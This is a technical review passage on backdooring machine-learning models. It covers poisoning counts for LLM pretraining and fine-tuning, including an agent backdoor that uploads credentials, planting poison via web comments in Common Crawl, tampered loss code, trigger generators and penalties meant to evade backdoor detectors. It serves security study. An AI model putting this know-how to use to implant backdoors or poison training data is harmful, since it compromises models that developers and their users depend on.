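Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the security company Semgrep, reported a far lower number in July 2026. According to Digital Trends, which cites The Register, she used ten poisoned examples to fine-tune an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) to write code that would let attackers run their own commands on someone else's machine. The work took about an hour and cost less than $100. She had earlier trained a model to swap one JavaScript coding convention for another even when told not to. She also found larger models easier to compromise than smaller ones.

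Ten is hard to compare with 250 or 1,000. Digital Trends writes that the model "reliably" produced vulnerable code, but does not give a success rate, name the model or mention a trigger. If the model wrote such code on every request, it had no backdoor in the strict sense, and it did not have to learn when to behave normally, which is part of what makes a backdoor hard to implant.

She also ran the training herself, so she could repeat ten poisoned examples as often as she liked, choose a large step size and leave out clean examples that might counteract them. A data supplier can't do any of this. He also doesn't pay for the training, so the $100 is a poor guide to his costs, which come from getting the examples into the dataset.

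### Why the numbers differ

| Hidden behaviour | Poisoned examples | Test of success | Who ran the training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish, from pretraining | 250 enough, 100 too few | Perplexity rises by more than 50 | Researchers standing in for an honest victim |
| Answers in German, from fine-tuning | 50 to 90 | More than 80% of triggered outputs | OpenAI's service, with settings chosen by the researchers |
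| Hidden tool call, from fine-tuning | None below 750, common from about 1,000 | At least 90% of triggered requests | Researchers playing the attacker |
| Vulnerable code, from fine-tuning | 10 | "Reliably" | The researcher who made the examples |

The gap between the gibberish and the tool call probably comes mostly from what the model has to learn. Almost any departure from normal text counts as gibberish, but the agent has to write one particular command alongside the one the user asked for. Its trigger is also harder to recognise. Souly and colleagues used phrases that hardly ever occur in normal text. In Pallakonda and colleagues' data, the poisoned and clean conversations differed only in the date and the extra command. The clean ones had dates from earlier years, so the model had to tell one year from another.

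How success is defined also matters. Among the four runs with 2,000 poisoned conversations, the ones that reached 89% and 23% both counted as failures. But an attacker may be quite satisfied with stealing credentials on one request in four. With a less strict definition of success, the sweep might have given a threshold below 750.

Two experiments can use the same number of poisoned examples but very different amounts of text, because what counts as an example varies. Poisoned pretraining documents averaged 1,680 tokens, while a question with a German answer is much shorter. A SilentCall conversation contains two or three user requests, along with the agent's commands and their results.

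A figure like 250 therefore applies only to one behaviour and one way of training. A developer should not treat a smaller number of suspicious documents as harmless, and a supplier would need many more than the minimum to be fairly confident of success.

### Two early ways into web data

In all these experiments, the researchers put the poison into the dataset themselves. An outsider who wants to poison a model's pretraining data has to put the poison on the web and hope that developers collect it. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (Carlini et al., 2023) showed that attackers can improve their chances by targeting sources that developers are known to use. Some datasets are lists of web addresses and don't include the files. If a listed domain has expired, an attacker can buy it and choose what later users of the list download from it.

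Their other target was Wikipedia, which anyone can edit. They estimated that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of its tokens. Souly and colleagues convert this to about 0.27% of Dolma, an open pretraining dataset, which would imply that Wikipedia supplies around 4% of Dolma's tokens. But Graf and colleagues put Wikipedia at only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a later version. Documents and tokens are different units, and the versions differ too, but the gap is large enough to make the 0.27% doubtful. The exact share matters less to an attacker who needs only 250 documents, because a small fraction of Wikipedia would be enough.

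### Comments on other people's websites

Most pretraining text comes from the rest of the web. An attacker doesn't own those pages, but many of them let visitors leave comments. Graf and colleagues estimate how often a comment would end up in a training set with a method called HALFLIFE, which multiplies three probabilities:

$$P(\text{included}) = P(\text{injectable}) \times P(\text{captured} \mid \text{injectable}) \times P(\text{not filtered} \mid \text{captured, injectable})$$

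A page is injectable if the attacker can place text on it. The text is captured if it remains after the crawler stores the page and another program converts the page to plain text. The page must then pass the developer's filters for bad data.

To estimate the first probability, the researchers scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, an organisation whose copies of the web supply most of the text in open pretraining datasets. They found comments on 3.4% of the pages. They replaced existing comments in the stored pages with poisoned ones averaging 37.5 words, without posting anything on real websites. After text extraction, 71.9% of the poisoned comments remained.

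For the last probability they used the filters of Dolma 3. Simple rules about length, repetition and the like let through 28.8% of the pages, a language filter passed 40.4% of those as English, and a quality classifier passed 47.1% of what remained. Together that is 5.5%, which gives

$$P(\text{included}) = 0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

or about 0.13%.

The filters remove most of the pages even without the poison. With the original comments, 7.2% of the pages survived, not much more than the 5.5% that survived with poisoned comments. Repeatedly rewording the poisoned comments did not significantly improve their survival.

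Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl is more than the whole of Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3. This is true, but an attacker would reach it only by commenting on every page that takes comments. For an attacker who wants a fixed number of documents, the more useful calculation is the number of attempts. To get 250 of them into the dataset, he would need about

$$\frac{250}{0.0013} \approx 190{,}000$$

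attempts. An attempt here means trying a crawled page, and about 97% of those pages have no comments at all. The number of comments he would actually post is closer to 6,500. Graf and colleagues consider the required volume feasible with automated posting.

### How far to trust 190,000

The estimate is optimistic for the attacker. It counts every page with comments as injectable, but many sites accept comments only from people with an account. In a separate count of 372,883 pages with comments, only 84,429 (23%) had forms that worked without an account. An attacker who could use only those would have to try more than 800,000 pages. Many sites also have spam filters and moderators, which don't show up in a stored copy of a page. The researchers checked that automated comments could be posted and extracted, but on their own copies of WordPress, the most common platform, with default settings.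 On a real site, the comment also has to stay up until the crawler's next visit.

A careful attacker might do better than the estimate, which assumes that he tries pages at random. The makers of open datasets publish their sources and filters, which could help him choose pages, though Graf and colleagues did not measure how much. They also suggest that models for less widely used languages may be easier targets, because a given number of comments makes up a larger share of the available text. This advantage may be smaller if the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share.

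A bigger uncertainty comes from combining two experiments that used very different poison. Souly and colleagues used 250 documents averaging 1,680 tokens, while a comment of 37.5 words is about 50 tokens and sits in the middle of someone else's page. Neither team tested whether 250 such comments can implant a backdoor. If success depends on the total amount of poisoned text, the attacker would need around 8,400 surviving comments, which would take more than six million attempts.

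The result also depends on whether the developer has a language model paraphrase web pages into cleaner prose before training on them, as some do. Graf and colleagues tested paraphrasing on poisoned pages that had already passed the filters. Claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3% of the pages, but a trigger followed by random characters survived in only 1.2%. In another test, the harmful answers survived in 70% of the pages but the trigger in only 6.7%. A backdoor is useless without its trigger, so paraphrasing is a much bigger obstacle to backdoors than to ordinary propaganda.

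### Why advertisements failed

Anyone can pay an ad network to show their text on a huge number of pages, but that text is unlikely to enter a training set through Common Crawl, which stores pages without running the scripts that display advertisements. Graf and colleagues examined 1,056,481 advertising slots on 330,567 stored pages and found no text advertisements. Almost 93% of the slots were empty.

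The researchers then loaded 10,000 pages in a full browser, as some other crawlers do. Most of the slots now filled, but 75.9% of them held separate frames whose contents do not become part of the page's text. Another 5.6% contained text, but advertisers wrote none of it. It was stray program code and topic links that Google generates when it has no advertisement to show. So an attacker could pay to show an advertisement to millions of readers without getting its text into the training set. The test left out sponsored articles and other advertisements that a website's owner places directly, but an attacker would find it hard to buy those in large numbers.

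### Getting into fine-tuning data

HALFLIFE covers only data from the web. An outsider could reach fine-tuning data only by becoming one of the developer's contractors or bribing one. He would then need far fewer attempts, because he writes directly for the dataset, but a person may read what he submits. Fifty questions with German answers might pass as a mistake in a multilingual project, but a thousand conversations in which an agent uploads credentials would be harder to explain. Every poisoned conversation in the SilentCall data contains the same command, so a developer who noticed one could find the rest with a text search.

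## How does a dishonest trainer implant a backdoor by changing the training objective?

A dishonest trainer can poison data, as a supplier can, but also controls the loss function. The trainer can therefore add a term for the backdoor alongside the terms that train the model on its intended task.

Adding terms to a loss is ordinary practice. A network with many weights can fit its training examples well and still do badly on new ones, and developers often counter this with a penalty on large weights:

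$$L(\Theta) = L_{\text{labels}}(\Theta) + \lambda \lVert \Theta \rVert^2$$

$L_{\text{labels}}$ is the average loss on the labelled examples, $\lVert \Theta \rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared weights, and $\lambda$ sets how much that sum counts. With $\lambda = 0.0001$, reducing the sum from 1,000 to 600 lowers the total loss by 0.04, so the change is still an improvement if it raises $L_{\text{labels}}$ by less than 0.04. Extra terms like this one, which push training towards properties beyond fitting the labels, are called training regularisation. A dishonest trainer uses such terms to push the model towards properties that serve the backdoor.

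### A loss with three terms

Ma and colleagues use such a loss for the backdoor that needs two conditions at once, such as sunglasses and a smile. A data supplier can balance clean, cover and dirty samples only through their numbers in the dataset. A trainer can put a weight on each kind:

$$L = L_{\text{clean}} + 0.3\,L_{\text{cover}} + 0.2\,L_{\text{dirty}}$$

The clean term keeps the model accurate on clean images. It also stops a smile alone from activating the backdoor, because the clean images include smiling people without sunglasses. The cover term keeps the model correct on triggered images where the backdoor should stay inactive, and the dirty term trains the model to output the target label on triggered images where the backdoor should activate.

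Suppose that at some point in training the average losses are 0.10 on clean images, 0.40 on cover samples and 2.0 on dirty samples. For a single image, these losses would mean that the network gives the label in the dataset a probability of about 90%, 67% and 14% respectively. The total is

$$0.10 + 0.3 \times 0.40 + 0.2 \times 2.0 = 0.10 + 0.12 + 0.40 = 0.62$$

The dirty samples account for almost two thirds of the total loss despite their small weight, so learning the backdoor can reduce the total most. But an increase of 0.1 in the clean loss raises the total as much as an increase of 0.5 in the dirty loss, which makes training less likely to reduce clean accuracy. The example uses averages for simplicity. Ma and colleagues use sums, so the number of images of each kind also affects the balance.

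They chose 0.3 and 0.2 after a few trial runs, which an attacker can do only if he controls the training. In their road-sign tests, the trigger was a white square and the second condition was simulated rain. A larger weight on the dirty term made the backdoor more reliable but also caused more false alarms, in which the square or the rain alone activated it.

### Training in two steps

Using all three terms from the start gave unstable results, so the researchers split the training into two steps. They first trained with only the clean and cover terms, to make the model about as accurate on clean images as an honestly trained one. Then they fine-tuned it with the full loss. On the road signs, two-step training reached an attack success rate of 99.2%, compared with 68.1% for one-step training at similar clean accuracy. One-step training also produced several times as many false alarms.

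Ma and colleagues attribute this to conflict between the terms of the training objective. The network must label a stop sign with the same white square differently depending on whether it is raining, although rain is otherwise useless for recognising signs. After the first step, the network already recognises the signs and ignores the square, so it probably only has to learn an exception for rain.

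Conflict can't be the whole explanation, though. In a simulated data-supplier attack on the same task, with poison making up 12% of the data, the victim's model also learned from clean, cover and dirty samples all at once, yet the attack success rate was 98.9%. Something else about the one-step run, perhaps its choice of weights, must have contributed.

### What extra examples can and cannot replace

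All three terms in this loss score the model's answers on labelled images. A data supplier can achieve much the same by changing how many images of each kind there are. For every 10,000 clean images, he would add 3,000 cover samples and 2,000 dirty samples. With the losses from the example above, honest training would then have an average loss of

$$\frac{10{,}000 \times 0.10 + 3{,}000 \times 0.40 + 2{,}000 \times 2.0}{15{,}000} \approx 0.41$$

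which is the trainer's 0.62 divided by 1.5. Dividing a loss by a constant doesn't change which weights minimise it, so in principle the supplier and the trainer are asking for the same model. In practice, a third of the dataset would be poison, when a supplier would rather stay at a few percent. He also can't decide when the victim's program starts using the dirty samples, so he can't reproduce the two-step schedule.

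A trainer can also add terms to the loss that no dataset can reproduce. Each layer of a network turns its input into a list of numbers, called a representation, and passes it to the next layer. A loss term can depend on these representations, on the weights, or on the gradient, which measures how steeply the loss changes with each weight. The ordinary penalty on large weights is a harmless example.

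Labelled examples can't replace such a term because two networks can have the same label loss on every possible dataset but different internal representations. In a common type of network, for example, we can multiply everything that feeds into one inner layer by ten and divide the weights leading out of that layer by ten. The changes cancel out, so the network gives the same answer to every input, but the representations in that layer are now ten times as far apart. A penalty on the distance between representations therefore distinguishes the changed network from the original.

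This distinction is an inference from the published formulas, not a claim that the papers make. *BELT* offers the best test of it, because Qiu and colleagues give a separate loss for each scenario. They want a backdoor that responds only to the complete trigger, so their cover samples carry a copy with 20% of it masked out. For data outsourcing, their loss simply adds up the ordinary losses on clean, dirty and cover samples, which is what an honest victim's program would do anyway. For model outsourcing, they add a term about representations:

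$$L_{\text{model}} = L_{\text{data}} + \lambda\left(\sum_{\text{dirty}} \lVert A(x) - C_{y_t}\rVert^2 + \sum_{\text{cover}} \lVert A(x) - C_{y}\rVert^2\right)$$

$L_{\text{data}}$ is the data-outsourcing loss, and $A(x)$ is the representation of image $x$ in a late layer of the network. $C_y$ is the centre of class $y$, a running average of the representations of clean images from that class. Each new clean image moves the centre 1% of the way towards its own representation. The weight $\lambda$ is 1 by default.

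The extra term pulls images with the complete trigger towards the centre of the target class, and images with an incomplete trigger towards the centre of their true class. This separates the network's internal representations of two kinds of trigger that look almost the same. Unlike the other loss, this term has an effect that labelled images cannot specify, so the trainer has to add it to the training objective.

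Training data also influence representations indirectly, so the distinction is less sharp in practice. Wang and colleagues mention an attack that brings the representations of clean and triggered inputs closer together by using different versions of the trigger at different stages. A data supplier can try something similar, but he can't add the distance between representations to the victim's training objective or measure it in her model.

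### Training the trigger along with the model

An attacker normally chooses the trigger before training starts. A trainer can instead let training find one. Doan, Lao and colleagues (2021), in *LIRA*, use a second network, a generator $g$, which produces a faint noise pattern for each image. The triggered image is $T(x) = x + g(x)$, and no pixel may change by more than a small limit. The classifier $f$ minimises

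$$0.5\,\mathcal{L}\big(f(x), y\big) + 0.5\,\mathcal{L}\big(f(T(x)), y_t\big)$$

over the training images, while the generator minimises only $\mathcal{L}(f(T(x)), y_t)$. The classifier therefore learns to respond to the noise, and the generator learns which noise the classifier responds to most readily. The resulting changes were only a thousandth to a two-hundredth of the size of the input.

Training both networks at once was difficult. Each update of the generator gives the classifier new triggered images, and adjusting to them can undo some of its progress on clean ones. The backdoor loss may also drop to zero so quickly that the classifier improves only slowly on clean images. Doan and colleagues first tried updating the generator only after a fixed number of classifier updates. This worked for handwritten digits, which a classifier learns in two or three passes through the data, but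 not for harder image sets that take several hundred. So they froze the generator after a certain number of rounds and kept training only the classifier.

The choice of 0.5 for both weights mattered little, because a larger weight on clean or triggered images only made the classifier reach its final performance on those images sooner. Ma and colleagues had to choose their weights more carefully, perhaps because their backdoor also had to stay inactive on some triggered images.

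Joint training is hard to categorize as either data poisoning or a change to the training objective. The classifier's loss contains only labelled images, and once the generator is frozen, the rest of the training is data poisoning with an unusual trigger. But the generator needs access to the classifier while it is learning, and a data supplier could only train it against a model of his own.

Like *LIRA*, the method in *Imperceptible Sample-Specific Backdoor to DNN with Denoising Autoencoder* (2023) gives each image its own trigger, but it does not train the generator jointly with the target model, so the trainer doesn't need a classifier at this stage. The method adds a visible edge pattern to each image, then uses a denoising network to turn the pattern into an imperceptible trigger. An attacker therefore needs control of training to fit the trigger to the victim's own model, but not to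 vary it from image to image.

*Backdoor Attack with Imperceptible Input and Latent Modification* (Doan, Lao and Li, 2021) extends the *LIRA* scheme with a penalty on the distance between the model's representations of clean and triggered images. The penalty is meant to evade defences that detect triggered inputs as a separate cluster in those representations.

The penalty uses the Wasserstein distance to compare the full sets of representations of clean and triggered images. In one dimension, this calculation sorts both sets and pairs their values in order, smallest with smallest. The distance is the square root of the average squared difference between paired values. If the clean images have the values 1, 2 and 6 and the triggered images have 3, 4 and 8, every pair differs by 2, so the distance is 2.

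Real representations have many dimensions, 512 in some of these experiments. The researchers therefore project both sets onto $K$ directions, calculate the one-dimensional distance $W_k$ along each, and combine the results:

$$R = \left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} W_k^2\right)^{1/2}$$

The usual method draws between 1,000 and 10,000 random directions, many of which reveal little. Doan, Lao and Li instead use one direction per class, so a ten-class model needs only ten. They take these directions from the weights that turn the representation into class scores. Clean and triggered images are likely to differ along these directions because the model uses them to tell classes apart.

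In Wang and colleagues' published formula, the penalty is part of the generator's objective, but they describe it as a term added to the training objective. The classifier still minimises a weighted loss on clean and triggered images, so the penalty affects it only through the noise that the generator learns to produce. *BELT* is the clearer example of a representation term that acts on the classifier directly, although both methods need access to the model's inner layers during training.

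### Tampering with the code that computes the loss

Code poisoning changes the objective too, although the attacker sees neither the data nor the finished model. In *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020) study an attacker who alters only the code that computes the loss. They assume the attacker knows the task, the general kind of data and the architectures the victim might choose, but not the victim's training settings.

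At each training step, the altered code calculates the ordinary loss on the current batch. It then makes triggered copies of the inputs, gives them the attacker's labels, calculates the loss on those and returns a weighted sum:

$$\ell = \alpha_0\,\ell_{\text{clean}} + \alpha_1\,\ell_{\text{dirty}}$$

The rest of the program updates the weights as usual, and the victim won't find the poisoned inputs in her dataset.

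The difficulty is choosing $\alpha_0$ and $\alpha_1$. A trainer can try several values, as Ma and colleagues did, but a blind attacker has to fix his code before he knows the data or the model. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov therefore have the code calculate the weights during training, with an existing method called the multiple gradient descent algorithm. It takes the gradients of the two losses, $g_0$ and $g_1$, and finds the mixture with the shortest combined gradient:

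$$\min_{\alpha_0,\,\alpha_1} \lVert \alpha_0\,g_0 + \alpha_1\,g_1 \rVert^2 \quad\text{where}\quad \alpha_0 + \alpha_1 = 1 \ \text{ and }\ \alpha_0, \alpha_1 \ge 0$$

Suppose the clean gradient has length 1, the backdoor gradient has length 3, and the two are at right angles. The expression to minimise is then $\alpha_0^2 + 9\alpha_1^2$, which is smallest at $\alpha_0 = 0.9$ and $\alpha_1 = 0.1$. With these weights, a small step lowers both losses by about the same amount. With equal weights, it would lower the backdoor loss about nine times as much as the clean loss, and the model could learn the backdoor at the expense of the main task.

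The researchers tested the attack on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million photos in 1,000 classes. A model trained from scratch with the backdoor labeled 99% of photos containing a nine-pixel pattern as "hen". Its accuracy on clean photos was 65.3%, the same as that of a model trained without the backdoor. To save computing time, the altered code added the backdoor loss only after the ordinary loss had fallen below 2. Ma and colleagues used a similar two-step schedule for a different purpose.

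In another experiment, the trigger was the name of the film director Ed Wood. The backdoored model classified 98% of film reviews containing the name as positive, compared with 53% for an honestly trained model. Its accuracy on clean reviews was 91.3%, compared with 91.4% for the honestly trained model. The attacker doesn't have to alter the input in this case, because anyone who mentions the name in a review activates the backdoor.

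A third model counted the faces in a photo, but when one particular pixel was switched off, it identified four chosen people with 62% accuracy. This backdoor is harder for a blind attacker to implant than the other two, because his code has to identify the people in the triggered photos to label them, either from information attached to the file or by running a separate classifier.

To test how much the calculated weights helped, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained a model to read two-digit numbers, with one trigger that made it add the digits and another that made it multiply them.

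| Weights on the losses | Clean accuracy | Success at multiplying | Success at adding |
|---|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | 95.8% | 1.0% | 9.6% |
| Fixed and equal | 94.5% | 94.0% | 93.1% |
| Calculated during training | 96.0% | 95.5% | 95.2% |

The reported gain in clean accuracy over fixed weights is at least 3%, but these figures show only about 1.6 percentage points. Fixed weights worked fairly well here, so the better argument for calculating the weights is that a blind attacker can't check whether guessed ones are good. The calculated weights also did better than poisoning any fixed share of each batch. A supplier's dirty samples are a fixed share of the dataset, but the code can change their weight at each training step.

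Both terms of this loss are computed on labelled inputs, so the attack is essentially data poisoning carried out inside the victim's own program. The code can also access the model during training, so an attacker who knows enough about the architecture could add terms computed on the model's internal representations.

### What the attacker needs

A contractor who trains a model, or a publisher who releases one, already controls the training, but someone who tampers only with loss code must get the change into a library and past its reviewers. In 2020, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found that the tests in three popular libraries checked only the loss's dimensions, not its value. *Deep Learning Backdoors* (2020) likewise calls it reasonable to assume that most machine-learning code has no correctness tests. Gao and colleagues add that loss code is hard to audit in practice. Libraries may have better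 tests today, but a test of the loss must allow for small differences between machines and training runs.

How much the attacker must know about the architecture depends on the terms he adds. Terms that score labelled inputs need only the model's outputs, so they work with almost any network. A blind attacker still has to allow for some details. For example, many image networks update running statistics with each batch, and a batch of images that all have the same label can skew them. The attacker needs to know more to use a representation penalty, because he has to pick a layer. *LIRA* and the work that extends it assume full access to the model's structure and weights.

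Some of these backdoors also require particular data or, later, access to the model's input images. For the smile-and-sunglasses backdoor, the trainer needs photos he can sort by whether the person is smiling. Ma and colleagues used celebrity photos already labeled this way, and they suggest that a program for detecting the feature could sort unlabeled photos. An attacker who trains a noise generator has to keep it and use it to alter each image digitally before it reaches the model, since he can't stick a different, nearly invisible noise pattern onto every road sign.

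Finally, the victim has to accept the model, or the code that trains it. A checkpoint contains the weights but not the loss that produced them, so she can't read the attacker's extra terms from the file. If she fine-tunes the model, her own loss replaces the attacker's, but he may have added terms meant to help the backdoor survive fine-tuning.

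## How much does control of training add to the same backdoor?

Gao and colleagues rated attack success highest for outsourced training, but they compared different attacks from different papers. A fairer test is to implant the same backdoor twice, once with poisoned data alone and once with control of the training.

Ma et al. and Qiu et al. both compared the same backdoor in image classifiers with and without control of training. In most of their tests, poisoned data alone gave a success rate close to 100%. Control of training mainly made the backdoor activate less often when it should have stayed inactive.

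### One backdoor by both routes

Ma and colleagues tested their backdoor, which activates only when a photo contains both a trigger and a second feature, such as rain or a smile. They call it a horizontal class backdoor because the second feature appears in many classes, so the backdoor affects some photos of many people instead of every photo of a chosen person.

The trigger was a small white square in the bottom-left corner. The researchers used three datasets:

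- 60,000 handwritten digits, with white writing on black paper as the second feature
- 39,209 German road signs in 43 classes, with simulated rain
- 5,261 photos of 200 celebrities, with a smile, an open mouth or glasses in three separate tests

In the supplier's version, poison made up 15% of the digit and face data and 12% of the road-sign data, split evenly between dirty samples and cover samples. That is well above the few percent a supplier would prefer. The trainer's version used the weighted loss and two-step schedule described in the previous section.

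Each cell of the table gives the supplier's result and then the trainer's. The two middle columns are false alarms.

| Task and second feature | Attack success rate | Activated by trigger alone | Activated by feature alone | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, black paper | 99.2% → 99.5% | 0.3% → 0.3% | 0.8% → 0.5% | 98.7% → 99.3% |
| Road signs, rain | 98.9% → 99.2% | 1.1% → 0.6% | 2.5% → 1.3% | 97.5% → 97.9% |
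| Faces, smile | 92.6% → 99.2% | 9.6% → 0.4% | 3.9% → 1.8% | 95.4% → 96.2% |
| Faces, open mouth | 93.8% → 98.4% | 8.2% → 2.8% | 4.7% → 2.3% | 96.1% → 96.4% |
| Faces, glasses | 98.4% → 97.9% | 5.6% → 1.2% | 7.5% → 2.7% | 95.9% → 97.3% |

Controlling the training helped most with smiles. The supplier's model misidentified nearly one in ten unsmiling people with a white square as the target person, compared with only one in 250 for the trainer's model. On road signs, the success rate hardly changed. Ma and colleagues suspect that smiles and open mouths are harder for a network to learn than glasses, which sit in the middle of the face. If so, poisoned data alone works less well with smiles and open mouths, so controlling the training can help more.

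### Did every measure improve?

The success rate fell for glasses and one false-alarm rate stayed the same for digits, so Ma and colleagues' statement that all four measures improved at the same time isn't quite true.

Both exceptions are probably noise. There were only 777 test faces, so the half-point drop for glasses amounts to four photos at most. The accuracy of the honestly trained face models also varied by about one point across the three face tests (97.6%, 96.5% and 96.7%), although smiles and glasses should make no difference to a model without a backdoor.

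By that standard, the success rate clearly rose in two of the three face tests, and both kinds of false alarm clearly fell in all three. On road signs, both false-alarm rates roughly halved.

Control of training also mattered less than the size of the network. On the road signs, the trainer had to use a smaller network and reached a success rate of 92.8%, compared with 98.9% for the supplier with the larger network. The user normally fixes the architecture, so the trainer may have to use a small network.

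### Better training or more poison?

A more serious problem with the comparison is that the supplier had a fixed amount of poison. A dishonest trainer can use as much as he wants, as *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (2025) also notes, so his advantage could come from the loss terms, extra poison, or both.

More poison helps a supplier. Ma and colleagues varied the poisoning rate on the road signs without changing the training. At 1%, the success rate was 72.4%, and the trigger alone activated the backdoor on 21.5% of images without rain. At 4%, the success rate was up to 92%, and both kinds of false alarm were below 5%. The table gives the figures for 12%. Extra poison alone therefore raised success and reduced false alarms, the same pattern that Ma and colleagues attribute to the trainer's loss.

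How much poison did the trainer use? The loss weights allow a rough estimate. Let $q$ be the share of training images that have the second feature, and suppose the trainer makes a triggered copy of every image, as the published formulas imply. Each clean image counts with weight 1, each cover sample with weight 0.3 and each dirty sample with weight 0.2. The poison's share of the total weight is then

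$$\frac{0.3\,(1-q) + 0.2\,q}{1 + 0.3\,(1-q) + 0.2\,q}$$

If half the images have the feature, the share is $0.25/1.25 = 20\%$, made up of 8% dirty samples and 12% cover samples. For any $q$, the share lies between 17% and 23%. The supplier's share on faces was 15%, with 7.5% of each kind. So by weight, the trainer had about as much dirty data as the supplier but considerably more cover data, which would help explain the fall in false alarms.

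This 20% applies only to the second step of training. The first step has no dirty samples, and its cover samples make up about 13% of the weight. If the two steps were equally long, the average would be 16.5%, slightly above the supplier's 15%. Ma and colleagues do not give the length of the steps or the value of $q$.

The number of images also differs, which the weights don't show. On faces, a 15% poisoning rate means about 790 poisoned photos, roughly 395 of them dirty. A trainer who makes a triggered copy of every photo, half of them with the feature, has about 2,630 dirty ones. Each counts for less, but the network is trained on many more different faces with the trigger. The supplier had about 2,350 dirty samples for road signs and 4,500 for digits, so he had by far the fewest for faces, where the trainer gained most. More variety could account for a good part of that gain. It can't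 be the only factor, because the glasses attack had just as few dirty samples and still succeeded 98.4% of the time.

However, the trainer may not have copied every image. In an object-detection test, Ma and colleagues made the model miss people in a blue T-shirt when it rained. They adjusted the loss weights as a trainer would, but added only 552 dirty and 552 cover samples to about 14,000 images. The attack succeeded 87% of the time.

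Two further experiments tested changes a supplier can make to the mix or look of the poison. At an 8% poisoning rate, a larger proportion of cover samples reduced false alarms but also reduced success, so changing the proportion can't explain how the trainer improved both on smiles. At a 3% rate, the researchers made the white square fainter on dirty samples than on cover samples and used the opaque square for the attack. This raised the success rate from 85.6% to 93.7%, with practically no change in false alarms. That 8.1-point gain is larger than any gain in success from controlling the training in the table above.

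The best evidence that a loss term can help without more poisoned data comes from an experiment on 25,331 medical images of skin. The backdoor was meant to activate only when the trigger was present and the patient was under 55, which is hard to see from a patch of skin. With the usual two-step training, the backdoor succeeded 75.9% of the time, but the trigger also activated it on 16.3% of images of older patients. The researchers then gave the network a second output and added a loss term that trained it to predict the patient's age group. With the other settings unchanged, success rose to 90.8% and false activations fell to 7.6%. Both versions assume a dishonest trainer, so comparing them does not measure the trainer's advantage over a data supplier, but a supplier could not have added the second output.

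### BELT at a fixed poisoning rate

Qiu and colleagues' comparison in *BELT* has less of this problem because they state a single poisoning rate for each attack. They narrowed four existing attacks. The supplier used only cover samples, while the trainer also added the loss term on representations. The poisoning rate was 1% for a patch of random pixels and for a faint Hello Kitty picture, 2% for a pattern that a second network generates for each image, and 10% for nearly invisible noise.

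They measure precision by what they call exclusivity:

$$\text{Excl} = 1 - \left(\frac{\lVert \delta_{\max} \rVert}{\lVert \delta_b \rVert}\right)^{(t_{\max}-t_{\min})\sqrt{N}}$$

Here $\delta_{\max}$ is the largest change to the trigger that still leaves it working, and $\delta_b$ is the largest change possible within the permitted range of pixel values, $t_{\min}$ to $t_{\max}$. $N$ is the number of pixels in the trigger. An exclusivity of 0% means the trigger works however much someone alters it, and 100% means only the exact trigger works. Nobody can calculate $\delta_{\max}$ exactly, so the researchers estimate it with a search on 100 images.

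On the German road signs, the results were:

| Trigger | Success, supplier → trainer | Exclusivity of the original attack | Exclusivity, supplier → trainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 100.0% → 100.0% | 0.0% | 84.1% → 89.3% |
| Faint picture | 99.4% → 100.0% | 3.9% | 20.7% → 24.2% |
| Nearly invisible noise | 100.0% → 100.0% | 23.3% | 25.8% → 29.7% |
| Generated pattern | 99.5% → 99.9% | 14.8% | 48.9% → 75.1% |

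Qiu and colleagues ran the same four attacks on two other image collections, making twelve comparisons in all. Exclusivity was higher with control of training in all twelve. The gain was between 2.5 and 7 points in ten comparisons, and 26 and 34 points in the other two, which both used the generated pattern. The success rate changed by between −0.5 and +2.5 points. Clean accuracy rose in six comparisons and fell in six, so control of training gave no advantage there.

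The exponent in the formula makes these gains look larger than they are. On CIFAR-10, the original patch still worked after a change of length 7.76, nearly the maximum possible. Cover samples reduced that length to 6.68, and the trainer's extra term reduced it to 6.36. By this measure, a supplier can narrow the backdoor by 14% and a trainer by a further 5%. Even at the trainer's exclusivity of 87%, the search could find heavily altered patches that activated the backdoor.

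One result from Qiu and colleagues goes against the general pattern. For another experiment, they trained 256 models in each scenario, with the same architecture and training settings. The average success rate was 99.7% for the original attack, 85.3% with cover samples alone and 95.4% with the extra loss term. Here, control of training added about ten percentage points, a difference unlikely to be due to chance with so many models.

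These models were much weaker than the others, with a clean accuracy of about 62% on CIFAR-10 instead of about 94%. A weak network may be less able to distinguish complete triggers from incomplete ones, so cover samples also suppress some of the activations that the attacker wants. This suggests that control seems to add so little elsewhere because poisoned data alone already succeeds 99% of the time. With smiles, open mouths and these weak models, poisoned data alone left more room for improvement, and control of training raised the success rate in all three cases.

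The evidence is also narrow. Both teams tested fairly small image classifiers and used the German road signs, and Huming Qiu is an author of both papers. Their main tables give one figure for each setting and don't show how much results vary between repeated runs. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's experiment with two-digit numbers, in which calculated loss weights beat fixed shares of poison, offers some independent support.

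### Collaborative learning and language models

The answer seems much clearer for collaborative (federated) learning. *Threats to Federated Learning* (2020) cites work from 2018 in which a single malicious participant did far better by manipulating their model update than by poisoning their data. *Data and Model Poisoning Backdoor Attacks on Wireless Federated Learning* (2023) likewise concludes that manipulating the model makes the backdoor succeed more often and last longer, but demands more of the attacker.

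But this advantage depends on the averaging used in collaborative learning. If a hundred participants count equally, the server divides each participant's change by a hundred. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (2023) explains that this cancels most of the effect of poisoned data, and that the shared model soon forgets the rest. An attacker who controls their own update can alter it to compensate. In ordinary outsourcing, no server averages the backdoor away, so a data supplier doesn't have this handicap and control of training adds less.

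For language models, *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes backdoors that activate only under certain conditions, such as an obsessive tone combined with a particular topic. About 5% of the fine-tuning examples met the condition and showed the hidden behaviour. A similar number were near misses with ordinary answers, which have the same function as cover samples. The researchers did not compare poisoning the data with controlling the training, but they trained each model long enough for its backdoor to work reliably. Choosing the training length requires no change to the loss, but it does require control of training, which a data supplier doesn't have.

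## Can a backdoor be put into a finished model without training it?

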